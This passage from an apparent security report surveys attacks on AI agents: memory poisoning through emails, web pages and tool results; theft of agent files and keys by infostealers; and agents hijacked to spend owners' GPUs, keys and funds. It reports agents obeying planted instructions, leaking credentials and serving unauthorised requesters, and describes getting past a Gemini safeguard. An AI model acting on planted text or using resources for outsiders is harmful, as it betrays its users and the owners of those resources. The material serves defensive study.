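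Across three agents using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, an average of 98.2% of attempts left the intended record in memory, and an average of 76.8% of victims' requests then produced the attacker's result. Two of the agents started with an empty memory and the third with four records, so the planted records had little competition. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, the success rate on one medical dataset fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, though it stayed above 80% on another medical dataset and on a shopping task. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) criticises the original evaluation for its largely idealised settings.

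MINJA is hard to use against a personal assistant. Ana's assistant takes requests only from Ana, so an attacker would first need access to her account.

### Agents that rewrite their own memory

*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker with less access, who can only publish a web page and wait for the agent to visit it. The target is a "self-evolving" agent, which updates its memory after each session to improve at its work.

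The experiments covered two kinds of memory, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. In a rolling history, ordinary injected text disappeared once newer material filled the available space, but text designed to renew itself was still there after all 20 later tasks. In a searchable store with 3,000 entries, an injected note saved during a shopping task may never come up when the user books a flight. Text designed to match many topics left about 240 copies in the store, compared with about 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious.

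The attack's success rate depended heavily on how the agent stored its experience. The attack succeeded in about 77% of later tasks when the agent kept the raw history, about 12% when it stored only its reflections on each task, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons. Condensing the history tends to remove the planted text as noise. *Zombie Agents* argues that condensing is not a real defence, because an instruction that survives it may become a permanent rule.

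The high figures also depend on a lot of exposure to the malicious page. The agents with a rolling history did three tasks designed to bring them to it, and those with a searchable store did 300. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that a store that removes duplicates would not accumulate hundreds of copies. They also point out that the researchers tested agents they had built themselves, and make the same criticism of MemoryGraft, an attack on agents' stored experience.

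Torres and colleagues tested an attack they call GhostWriter on five existing agent designs with four models. The attacker emails an agent that monitors the user's inbox and saves every message it processes to memory. The email might claim that a colleague has a new address, so that the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker. About 98% of the planted messages reached memory, and about 60% affected the agent when the user later made a relevant request.

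The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because an agent that saves every email will also save a malicious one unless the software garbles it while saving it. The 60% is more informative, because that stage requires the model to retrieve the false information and use it.

### One email, and an agent that chooses what to save

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the situation closest to Ana's. The attacker sends a single email, gets no feedback and cannot try again. The agent reads the email among ordinary messages and decides for itself whether to edit its memory. An attack counts as successful only if the agent saves the false memory, its visible reply gives no sign of this, and the memory changes its behaviour in a later session.

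Five kinds of simple, hand-written email got nothing into memory in 56 test cases against GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues then trained a separate model to write the emails, using a local imitation of a personal agent for practice. The result, which they call MemGhost, succeeded in 87.5% of cases against OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent built on Claude Code's software with Sonnet 4.6.

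Those figures are for background work, in which the agent checks the inbox on a schedule while the user isn't watching. When the user asked the agent to check the mail, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. When the user also asked the agent to report what it had done, they fell much further, to 1.8% for OpenClaw and 23.2% for the Claude agent. But OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of these cases, so a user who noticed something odd would have needed to remove it.

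The way the injected text was written helps explain why the studies' results differ. Hand-written text failed on recent models for Zhang and colleagues, and untrusted content rarely worked for Gadgil and colleagues, but optimised text often succeeded. The agents also differ: OpenClaw is meant to learn about its user from the inbox, whereas a coding agent has less reason to rewrite its project instructions after reading a web page. Nobody seems to have tried MemGhost's emails in the *Bad Memory* workspace, so it isn't clear how much of the gap each difference explains.

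| Study | What the attacker can write | How it gets into memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgil and colleagues | Text in a memory file | The researchers put it there | 0% to 100% success, depending on model and goal |
| Dong and colleagues | Requests to a shared agent | The agent saves records of past requests | 98.2% stored, 76.8% success |
| *Zombie Agents* | A web page | The agent updates its memory after repeated visits | About 77% success with raw history, 3% to 15% with condensed memory |
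| Torres and colleagues | An email | The agent saves each email it processes | About 98% stored, about 60% affected later behaviour |
| Zhang and colleagues | One email | The agent decides whether to save it | 0% for hand-written emails, 87.5% and 71.4% for trained ones |

Even a low attack success rate can matter for an agent that reads a lot. In a stylised model by Xu and colleagues, each encounter with outside content has a probability p of leaving a retrievable poisoned entry, so the probability of at least one such entry after N encounters is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, an agent that has read 1,000 messages has about a 63% chance of holding at least one. The formula assumes that the encounters are independent and that nobody detects or deletes poisoned entries. Xu and colleagues do not claim that it estimates real risk.

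### Comparing memory systems

Most of these studies test one attack on a few memory designs. *MemoryDojo*, from November 2026, tests the same attacks on five open-source memory systems, which store information as linked notes, graphs, layered memory, extracted facts, or a mix of facts and episodes. It joins tasks from AgentDojo into 155 sequences of 3 to 60 sessions. The attacker's text enters once, in the result of one tool call, and the agent then continues its normal work.

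All five systems were susceptible, but to very different degrees. Adapting the planted text to each memory system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%. A result for one agent's memory therefore doesn't reliably predict the result for another's, even if both agents use the same model.

Yang, Bullwinkel and their co-authors also distinguish two ways planted text can come back. The original entry may stay in memory, or the agent may retrieve it, act on it and save a record of what it did, which creates another entry with the same content.

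Studies of these attacks also measure success in two ways. One is the share of sequences in which the attacker achieves the goal at least once after the session in which the text arrived. The other is the share of all later tasks in which the attacker achieves it. The 12% in *Zombie Agents* is an average across tasks, so it could mean that a few agents followed the attacker's instructions constantly or that most followed them occasionally.

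The main model in these tests was GPT-5.6-Luna, which is newer than the models in the other studies but no longer among OpenAI's latest. Published tests of memory poisoning do not yet appear to cover models released since autumn 2026. Some of those models may refuse more planted instructions, but the Opus 4.7 results suggest that refusing an instruction and removing it are different skills, so a test would need to measure both.

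### Demonstrations on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Code

Security researchers have also shown lasting control in consumer products. In May 2024, a researcher who writes the security blog Embrace The Red reported to OpenAI that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent a fuller demonstration, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT's Mac application send the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to an outside server in every new conversation.

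OpenAI released a fix in September 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the fix blocked the route used to send out stolen data, but a website or document could still make ChatGPT store a memory. Radware's later *ZombieAgent* demonstration, which is unrelated to the *Zombie Agents* paper, also wrote lasting instructions into ChatGPT's memory, using a file that the user shared.

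Google's Gemini had a safeguard that generally stopped it from using sensitive tools, apparently including memory, while it processed untrusted material. Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published in February 2025, describes a document that got around this safeguard by getting Gemini to save false facts about the user once the user had replied to its summary. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. The rating has some merit, since the user had to continue the conversation and Gemini displayed a notice when it saved a memory. According to the post, the attack may be rare, but its effect on an individual could still be significant.

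In Cisco's demonstration on Claude Code, the attacker started from a much stronger position, with malicious code running on the user's machine. The user had asked the agent to set up an untrusted project and approved the installation of its software packages, one of which ran the code. The code overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine and changed settings so that the effect survived restarts. It also turned automatic memory back on if the user had disabled it. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to store a secret key, it recommended putting it directly in the project's shared code and gave no warning.

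In the comparison of compromises above, this attack starts with an infected machine and leads to an agent with poisoned memory. An attacker who can run code on Ana's computer hardly needs her assistant to gain access. But poisoning the assistant's memory gives the attacker a way to keep control, because removing the malicious package would not restore the files it had changed.

Claude Code had been placing text from these memory files in the system prompt, which has the highest authority. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which Cisco says significantly reduces the problem. The change lowers the weight the model gives to the notes, but does not stop a malicious program from editing them. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the user of the machine, and any scripts that run as that user, as fully trusted, and that users are responsible for checking the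 packages they install.

That position is standard for ordinary software, which can't easily defend itself against its user's account. It applies less well to an agent that offers to install the packages itself, as Claude Code did in the demonstration.

### Use outside research

The largest documented set of real attempts to plant memories comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies had hidden the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. Anyone who clicked would also ask their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

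Microsoft says every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers. It counted attempts to alter an assistant's memory, not successful changes. How well the prompts worked varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Still, some of the prompts promoted health and financial sites, where a biased recommendation could do damage. Free tools let any website add such a button.

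There does not yet seem to be a confirmed case of a criminal taking lasting control of someone's agent with only an email or a web page. The nearest case is a campaign that the security company Snyk documented and Gadgil and colleagues cite. Malicious skills on ClawHub, a public registry for OpenClaw, altered agents' memory files in order to persist, but the attackers got in through software that users had chosen to install.

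## Theft of an agent's stored data and keys

Malicious software that can rewrite an agent's memory files can usually also copy them, along with any keys on the same machine. Criminals already have tools for this called infostealers, which search an infected computer for passwords, browser cookies and other valuable files and send copies to their operators. Infostealers existed long before AI agents, but an agent's stored data and keys give them more to steal.

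### What a copy reveals

Rubín leads a threat research team at the security company Gen Digital. In *Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, he divides the data that AI tools store into access and context.

An agent gets access through tokens and keys. An access token eventually expires, but a thief who has a refresh token can sometimes exchange it for new access tokens. If Ana's assistant stores the settings for its MCP servers in a plain file, that file may also contain keys to her company's code, databases or cloud services. A device key proves that a message comes from a particular machine.

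Context is everything that shows who the user is and what they are doing. Ana's conversation history could include her customers' emails, unreleased code, the names of her company's servers and any password she pasted in while debugging. Her saved preferences reveal less, though they could help someone write a convincing email in her name. The files that set the agent's behaviour show which actions it takes without asking her.

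Rubín thinks stolen browser cookies and agent files are more dangerous together than either is alone. A cookie may let an attacker into an account, and the files can show which projects are behind it and which other systems the attacker might reach. A transcript could save the attacker days of reconnaissance.

### Reading state and changing it

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged. Ana's assistant would behave as before, and comparing its memory with an earlier backup would not reveal the theft. Memory poisoning changes the stored text, and the attacker may never see what else the memory contains. Security engineers call theft a loss of confidentiality and poisoning a loss of integrity.

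Theft is not a hijack either, because the agent does nothing outside its task. Theft leads to a takeover if the thief uses a stolen credential to connect to the agent and give it instructions. If the thief uses Ana's mailbox token without going through the assistant, that is ordinary account theft.

### The OpenClaw theft of February 2026

Hudson Rock, a company that tracks data taken by infostealers, reported an infection in which malware copied a victim's OpenClaw files. Paubox's *First infostealer malware caught stealing OpenClaw AI agent credentials* cites BleepingComputer for the date, 13 February 2026. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer that criminals have used since late 2018.

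The malware used a general routine that collects files with certain extensions and folders with certain names, and had no component for OpenClaw. It is somewhat unclear how general the routine was, because Hudson Rock gives OpenClaw's own folder as an example of those names. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* accordingly describes attackers as apparently hunting for OpenClaw's secrets, but Hudson Rock says the malware may have taken the agent's files inadvertently while looking for standard secrets.

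The table shows what an attacker could do with each type of stolen file. The gateway is the background program that OpenClaw uses to receive requests and run tools.

| Stolen file | What it contained | What it could allow | What else an attacker would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main configuration | Gateway token, email address, location of the working folder | Connecting to the victim's agent, or posing as the victim's own software in requests to the gateway | A token that still works and, for a remote connection, a network port open to outsiders |
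| Device keys | A public and a private key | Signing messages as the victim's device, and perhaps reaching encrypted logs or paired cloud services | A gateway or service that still trusts the key |
| Behaviour file | The agent's principles and limits | Learning what the agent does on its own initiative | Nothing to read it, but write access to change it |
| Memory files | Probably daily logs, private messages and calendar events | Learning about the victim's life and work | Nothing |

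The port does have to be open, but that may not be rare. The Hacker News cites a SecurityScorecard analysis that found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. Hudson Rock does not report whether this victim's installation was among them. Hudson Rock also inferred what the memory files contain. It expects them to hold a lot because the behaviour file instructed the agent to be bold about reading and organising things.

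Hudson Rock also writes that an attacker could use the files for a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity. That conclusion comes from an automated risk assessment by the company's AI system. Nobody observed an attacker connecting to the agent, signing a message with the device key or using the memory files, and there is no evidence that the malware changed them.

### Malware built to take agent data

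Hudson Rock predicted that infostealer developers would soon add modules for agents' files. In March 2026, Intel 471's *OpenClaw* (2026) still described this as a possibility.

Vincent and Rousseau's *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (late May 2026) describes an infostealer that criminals spread through imitation pages for Claude Code and other developer tools. Vincent and Rousseau call it the first built specifically to steal keys from AI coding assistants. Another infostealer, Kynx, has a module that targets eight tools, including Claude Code and Codex, according to Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data From AI Coding* (2026). For several of these tools, it takes the local database of session and workspace data. A seller was already advertising Kynx in January, so whether the other infostealer was first depends on when Kynx gained that module.

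*New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports that in October Symantec found that new versions of the Aoki infostealer took credentials and session files from Claude, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Earlier versions had ignored AI-related files. Eight days later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reported that Check Point had identified Aokigahara, an infostealer with similar targets. The two may be related, given their similar names.

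Rubín explains that many infostealers receive their search rules remotely, so an operator can add an agent's folder without rebuilding the malware, and computers already infected will start sending the new files. Over three months, his company detected two malware families, both of which collect agent data, among tens of thousands of its users. A detection does not mean that data was stolen.

AI keys are still a small share of the secrets that infostealers steal. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that keys for AI platforms made up about 5% of the secrets in one dataset of infected machines, compared with 46% for Amazon's cloud service. The 5% understates what an agent's files can expose, because a coding agent may also hold cloud keys.

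Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined data from 5,871 infected machines that criminals had released for free on 2 August 2026. It found 561 different Anthropic login tokens on 404 of the machines, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found 24 working keys for four AI services. Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens, but this depends on counting Google logins, which were on 4,144 machines and also cover Gmail and other Google services. An unexpired token may still not work, because the provider may have cancelled it or the user's employer may accept connections only from known addresses.

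Criminals do use some of what they steal. At the end of August, Anthropic warned that infostealers were taking Claude session cookies and that attackers were using them to enter accounts and consume the owners' paid usage (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Warning*; Arntz, 2026, *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense*). This is ordinary account theft. There is still no evidence that anyone has used stolen files to direct a victim's own agent.

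### How ordinary work copies secrets

An agent can also spread secrets itself, without malware, by moving them from a protected place to a less protected one as it works.

Niu, Qu and colleagues tested this in June 2026 as part of SafeClawArena, a set of 406 tasks (*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, 2026). They ran OpenClaw and two variants, NemoClaw and SeClaw, with five models each. NemoClaw runs the gateway and the tools under separate system accounts, and SeClaw adds a wider range of defences. Every task started in a fresh, closed environment with fake credentials that each contained a unique marker. A program then searched for the markers in nine kinds of output, including replies, outgoing messages, memory and logs. The tests used real agent software and simulated Google services.

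Most of the tasks involve planted text or a malicious skill. Some of them need only an honest user with a normal request:

- A user asks the agent to investigate a connection problem and save the key findings. The agent saves the database password with them, and repeats it weeks later when the user asks what they found.
- OpenClaw hides known types of credential on the screen, but its log file records the full contents of every tool call. When the user asks for a review of recent activity, the agent reads the log and can print the credentials in its answer.
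- Two agents share a workspace. The first reviews the project's configuration and writes the result to shared notes, and the second loads those notes when it starts, although its own task doesn't require any passwords.

Secrets can also spread within one long conversation. If the agent reads a password while fixing a database, the password is still in its context when the user later asks for an onboarding document, and the agent may include it.

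Niu and colleagues put the log, workspace and long-conversation tasks in a group of 146 tasks that test whether credentials cross a boundary. The memory task is in a different group. The table gives the attack success rate for the 146 tasks, then their average security score, which falls from 1 towards 0 as the agent leaks more credentials or more serious ones.

| Model | OpenClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|
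| GPT-5.1-Codex | 60.3%, 0.32 | 30.1%, 0.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8%, 0.43 | 14.4%, 0.93 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.5%, 0.35 | 50.0%, 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.2%, 0.58 | 41.1%, 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2%, 0.67 | 17.1%, 0.94 |

These models are no longer current. SeClaw's defences greatly helped the two GPT models, but attacks on the other three succeeded more often. Niu and colleagues attribute this increase partly to SeClaw making the model send notifications through a form with required fields. Some models that had left credentials out of a freely written message put them in the form.

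The two measures sometimes disagree. Opus 4.6 had a higher attack success rate on SeClaw than on OpenClaw, but also a much better security score. Its 8.2% attack success rate on OpenClaw makes it look safer than it was, because a security score of 0.67 means that it often leaked something. An agent may hide an API key and still reveal a database password, which a single yes-or-no result can't show.

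Scores varied most on the log tasks. On SeClaw, Opus 4.6 scored 0.91 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.03. SeClaw keeps a fuller record of what the agent does, which helps investigators but also gives the agent more secrets to repeat.

Some of the tasks are open to dispute. In one category, the user asks to see everything in the project's configuration and the agent shows it, including passwords. This is arguably what the user wanted, but the reply stays in the transcript, where an infostealer could find a password that had previously been in only one file.

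SeClaw's memory audit and rollback reduced successful attacks on memory by only about one percentage point. This is unsurprising for secrets the agent saved itself, because there is no tampering to detect. Niu and colleagues expect a credential vault to help more, since it would give the model only a reference to each key. None of the three platforms had one, so the study did not test it.

### Extracting memory through queries

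Someone who can talk to an agent may be able to read its memory without accessing the files. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) tested this on two agents that stored past users' requests as examples for later ones. One searched health records for clinicians and the other shopped online. Both ran on GPT-4o, and each had 200 records in memory. The attacker, an ordinary user, asked the agent to reveal the examples it had just retrieved.

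Thirty such requests extracted 50 different records from the health agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The health agent retrieved four records per request, so 30 requests could expose at most 120. The shopping agent retrieved three per request, so its limit was 90.

The shortfall arose mostly because many requests retrieved the same records. They retrieved only 55 different records from the health agent and 27 from the shopping agent. The agents revealed nearly all of these, so privacy protection by the model explains little of the shortfall.

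The way an agent searches its memory affects how much it leaks. The health agent compared requests by their spelling. When the researchers made it compare meanings instead, using the same method as the shopping agent, the number of extracted records fell from 50 to 20. A larger memory leaked more records but a smaller share. With the original search method, the health agent leaked 31 of 50 stored records, and 59 of 500.

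This attack, like MINJA, depends on many people sharing one memory. The obvious defence is to give each user a separate memory, which many products do. An attacker who can only send requests from their own account would then extract only their own records.

*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) presents SPORE, an attack that gets around that separation. The attacker controls a tool that the victim's agent uses. The tool's responses place an instruction in the agent's short-term memory and then lead the agent to retrieve the victim's long-term memory piece by piece. SPORE extracted 80.0% of the records with no limit on how often it could be triggered, and 47.0% with a limit of 20 triggers. These rates cannot be compared with the 2025 results because the attacker has a different kind of access.

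SPORE's goal is to read the victim's records, but it also has to alter what the agent remembers in order to continue. An infostealer copies the same records from a disk without altering anything.

### What replacing keys can and cannot undo

The thief's copies stop working if Ana ends her open sessions and replaces every key her assistant stored, including those in her MCP settings. Rubín advises doing this from a clean device because, as SOCRadar warns, an infostealer still on her machine would send the thief the new passwords too.

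Ana can't cancel the rest of the archive, such as a customer's email or a page of source code, once someone has copied it. Rubín gives the example of an employee who used an assistant to develop a confidential prototype. The stolen history could reveal an invention before the company has patented it, and replacing every key wouldn't undo that loss.

An expired token no longer opens an account, but it can still contain personal information. Okta examined 44,791 tokens of a common type in its dataset, most of them unrelated to AI, and found that 17.7% contained a readable name, email address or phone number. A scammer can use these details to target a particular person as a user of a particular service.

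Ana would therefore have to read her old transcripts to find out what the thief now knows. She can change any password she finds in them, but if they contain her customers' details, her company may have to tell them.

Browsers and websites are beginning to support a method that ties a login token to one device, so a copy would not work elsewhere, but this does not protect a conversation history. Encrypting the history may not help much either, because, as Rubín points out, an application that unlocks its files for any program running as the user will also unlock them for an infostealer. He recommends that developers of agents keep less of this material on the user's machine. That would make an assistant less useful to someone like Ana, who relies partly on its memory of her work.

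## Use of an agent's tools and resources without stealing them

If Ana's assistant kept every key in a vault, an infostealer would find few to copy. The assistant could still use the keys, though, so someone who can get it to do a job for them doesn't need to steal the key the job is billed to.

*Beyond Direct Access* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "agent resource hijacking" for attacks that induce an agent to use a valuable resource for the attacker's goal, without the attacker obtaining the resource or its credential. For example, an agent might refuse to reveal the key to a paid AI service, but still make many calls with that key when asked to process some data. The key is valid, and its owner is billed for the calls.

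Replacing the key would stop a thief, but it doesn't help here because the agent receives the new key and can use it the same way. The owner has to change what the agent will do or who it will do it for.

Other researchers have studied attacks that draw agents into long chains of tool calls to run up their owners' costs. These attackers can do damage without gaining anything, unlike a resource hijacker, who gets useful work out of the agent.

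### An outsider's job on an organisation's GPU

Zeng and colleagues give the example of an organisation that owns a GPU, a processor suited to training AI models. An agent with access to it works for the maintainer of a software project, who may use the GPU to test the project's official code. An outsider then gets the agent to train a personal model on the GPU.

The two jobs may look much alike on the computer, since each starts a program, occupies the GPU and saves files. Whether a job is an attack depends on who requested it, who owns the GPU and who benefits. The table adds two harder cases to the published example. The organisation owns the GPU in all four.

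| Job | Who requested it | Who benefits | Authorised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing the project's code | The maintainer | The organisation | Yes |
| Training the outsider's model | The outsider | The outsider | No |
| Training the maintainer's personal model | The maintainer | The maintainer | Only if the organisation allows personal use |
| Training the outsider's model after the agent reads a planted instruction | Nobody with authority, since the maintainer asked for something else | The outsider | No |

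Checking who sent the request is enough to stop the outsider who asks openly. It doesn't settle whether the maintainer may train a personal model, which depends on what the organisation allows the GPU to be used for. It also fails when the maintainer sends the request but the agent picks up a planted instruction while carrying it out, as in Li's example of the failed computing job.

Zeng and colleagues therefore want the source of the task, the owner of the resource, the permitted purpose and the actual beneficiary to match. The purpose and the beneficiary are hard to establish from an ordinary log. GPU time also can't be recovered once an outsider has used it.

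### What ResourceHijackBench measured

To find out how often agents allow this, Zeng and colleagues built ResourceHijackBench, a set of simulated attacks on six categories of resource. They based the categories on psychological and sociological theories of what people value, so they include reputation and contacts as well as computers.

A language model generated 300 scenarios, 50 for each category, and wrote three versions of the attacker's request for each scenario, for a total of 900 prompts. Each scenario specifies a resource, its normal use, the attacker's goal and a cover task that makes the request look routine. The agent received one request per case and had five minutes to act on it. Local programs simulated the GPUs, accounts and chat services. They also recorded what the agent did, because an agent may report success without having used the resource.

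Zeng and colleagues also ran a paired test in which the attacker asked for the resource itself, or for the means to control it, and everything else stayed the same. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates among the four models they tested on OpenClaw.

| Category | Examples | Agent uses it for the attacker | Attacker asks to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | GPUs, storage, bandwidth | 55.3% to 82.4% | 0% to 5.4% |
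| Condition | Keys, tokens, permissions | 80.0% to 94.7% | 0% to 6.3% |
| Energy | Usage quotas, cloud budgets | 79.3% to 93.9% | 0% to 6.1% |
| Social and symbolic | Official accounts, a maintainer's identity | 60.0% to 85.3% | 0% to 7.3% |
| Information and knowledge | Private code, internal documents | 87.3% to 97.9% | 12.1% to 20.7% |
| Interaction | Team chat, email, approval processes | 58.0% to 96.0% | 2.0% to 7.4% |

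Averaged over the categories, resource hijacking succeeded in 70.0% of cases with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 82.8% with Qwen3.8-Max, 84.1% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 89.6% with GPT-5.5. Direct requests for the resource succeeded in only 3.4% to 7.6%. The gap between the two rates was 62.4 percentage points for Gemini and 84.0 for GPT-5.5, so a model that rarely reveals keys can still often use them for a stranger.

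The distinction between using and stealing is less clear for knowledge, because an outsider who gets an agent to answer questions from a private document has both used the document and obtained part of it. That may be why direct requests worked better in this category than in any other.

In most of the attacks that failed against Gemini, the agent never used the resource and gave no safety reason, so its low average doesn't mean that it was the most careful model. Refusals and other safety responses accounted for only 4.8% of Gemini's failed cases, compared with about half for each of the other models. Gemini blocked about 1.4% of all attacks for safety reasons and GPT-5.5 about 5.3%, even though more attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5.

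The harness also made some difference. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model, the average was 84.1% on OpenClaw and 72.3% on Codex. Zeng and colleagues ran Codex with approval requests turned off and full access to the test machine, so they measured the Codex figure without the two controls that would normally hinder an attacker.

Fixed rules decided the clear cases, and GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models under test, judged the rest. GPT-5.5 rechecked only the cases it had first labeled safe, so any correction raised the success rate. These choices could have biased the scores, but they could not plausibly account for a gap of more than 60 points between the two kinds of request. The four models tested include none from Anthropic or OpenAI's GPT-6 series, whose rates could be quite different.

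### An unauthorised requester is not a compromised agent

In many of these cases, the attacker takes the user's place and makes a request, without compromising the agent first. The test is whether the agent will serve a person who has no right to the resource. This still counts as a hijack because the agent does work its operator never meant it to do, but it differs from a case where an email redirects Ana's assistant while it works for her.

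An agent normally does what its user asks. If it has no separate information about who is asking, it must rely mostly on the wording of the request, and each request came with a cover story. The high success rates therefore partly reflect this missing information, which a better model could not supply for itself.

The results are therefore directly relevant to an agent that many people can address, such as one in a group chat or on a public website, but they are a poor guide to a personal assistant like Ana's, because ResourceHijackBench's averages don't isolate how often an outsider's planted text succeeds. The averages also don't measure lasting control, because each case consisted of one request.

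An attacker may be able to come back without planting anything. A shared agent that accepts a stranger's request will probably accept similar ones until its owner restricts who can use it.

### Moltbook, Lark and a burrito bot

Zeng and colleagues tried two such requests outside the simulation. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the attacker asked an agent to evaluate a model on some samples. The agent ran the evaluation through its paid connection to an AI service and returned the results without revealing the key. In a group on Lark, a workplace chat application, an agent fine-tuned a model for the attacker on the GPU available to it.

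The researchers set up both agents themselves, so no outside organisation lost anything. They also chose what the agents could access, and a careful owner might not connect a GPU to a group chat that outsiders can join. Without a count of failed attempts, the two cases show only that this kind of misuse can work on real services.

People have done something similar to a company for fun. According to Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, developers found that the restaurant chain Chipotle's ordering chatbot would also write computer code. One of them connected it to a coding tool so that anyone could program at Chipotle's expense. Chipotle then changed its chatbot to prevent this.

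Lawyers who spoke to Gizmodo doubted that this was criminal hacking, because the chatbot was free to the public and nobody had guessed a password. One compared it to taking too many free samples in a shop. Another thought that Chipotle might have a claim under its terms of use, but that the cost to the company was small. She saw more legal risk in the developer's invitation to do the same to other companies.

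A larger loss occurred on 4 May 2026 (the date given in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*), when an outsider got tokens out of a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, the attacker never obtained the wallet's private key. Grok published a reply to the attacker's post, and Bankrbot, a separate payment bot, treated the reply as an instruction to send the tokens.

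Bankrbot's developer said that 80% of the money had been returned. He also said that an earlier version of the bot ignored everything Grok posted, to prevent this kind of attack, but that the team lost this protection when it rewrote the software. The team has since added a stronger block. CryptoSlate points out that limits on recipients and amounts would have worked however the model interpreted the post.

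Such limits would also catch mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent about $450,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for about $320. Reports treated this as an error, not an attack. Software that compares each payment with a fixed maximum doesn't need to determine whether an excessive payment is a mistake or an attack.

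### How ResGate checks a request

Zeng and colleagues propose a defence called ResGate. It examines a request before the agent starts work and separates two questions that a model would otherwise answer together.

A small language model reads the request and fills in a form stating whether the request would use a valuable resource, which of the six categories the resource belongs to, what the requester wants it for and what kind of action this would be. The actions include checking the resource's status, consuming it, transferring it and taking control of it. If the form lists no valuable resource, the request goes straight to the agent.

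Ordinary code decides whether the requester may do this by looking up the category and the action in a fixed list of permissions. The harness supplies the requester's identity, as it would after a login, and the code ignores any claim in the request to have permission. Neither the model nor the agent's tools can change the list. If the form is unusable or the list has no matching permission, the code rejects the request.

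The separation prevents a request from gaining a permission through persuasive wording. At worst, the wording can mislead the small model about what the request involves.

Zeng and colleagues tested ResGate on OpenClaw with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They paired each attack with a normal task in which the owner used the same resource properly.

| Category | Attacks that succeeded, without and with ResGate | Normal tasks completed, without and with ResGate |
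|---|---|---|
| Material | 76.9%, 12.7% | 85.3%, 97.3% |
| Condition | 92.0%, 32.7% | 98.7%, 90.0% |
| Energy | 93.9%, 19.3% | 93.3%, 94.7% |
| Social and symbolic | 85.3%, 6.0% | 82.0%, 88.7% |
| Information and knowledge | 87.3%, 58.7% | 88.0%, 87.3% |
| Interaction | 68.9%, 12.0% | 95.3%, 78.0% |
| Average | 84.1%, 23.6% | 90.4%, 89.3% |

The three existing defences in the comparison did worse. AgentDoG left the attack success rate almost unchanged at 83.0%. A written safety policy in the agent's instruction file lowered it to 57.1%, and LlamaFirewall to 55.1%. But with either of these two, the agent completed only about 65% of normal tasks, so they seem to have worked partly by making the agent do less overall.

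Zeng and colleagues calculated the 23.6% without new runs. They took the 750 attacks that had succeeded without a defence, used ResGate to make one decision on each, and counted every attack it let through as successful. By that count, ResGate stopped roughly 72% of them.

During these tests, the list allowed strangers only to check the status of a resource. If an attack got through, the small model must have either failed to detect a valuable resource in it or misclassified it as a status check. These errors were most common for knowledge, where ResGate stopped only about a third of the attacks that had worked before. This is probably because a question about an internal document looks much like any other request to read and summarise something.

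Completion of normal tasks fell only slightly on average, but the change varied widely by type of task. It fell by more than 17 points for tasks involving chat, email and approvals, and by almost 9 for those involving keys and permissions, but rose by 12 points for those involving material resources. ResGate can only reject requests, which doesn't make an agent better at its tasks, so something else must have differed between the runs. The small average drop may therefore understate how much legitimate work ResGate blocks.

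The permissions in the tests were also unusually simple. One user could do everything and everyone else could do almost nothing, whereas employees in a real organisation have different rights. Putting a resource in the wrong category would matter more there. ResGate's instructions class GPUs as energy and money as material, while the benchmark classes GPUs as material and budgets as energy. This mismatch made no difference in the tests because every category had the same permissions, but it might matter if an employee were allowed to use the GPU and not the budget.

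### What a check on the first request misses

ResGate's small model reads only the current request. When Ana asks her assistant to fix the invoice page, ResGate would allow it because the request is hers and she has permission. The customer's email enters the prompt later, after ResGate has made its only decision. ResGate would also miss a note planted in memory weeks ago, because the note isn't part of Ana's request.

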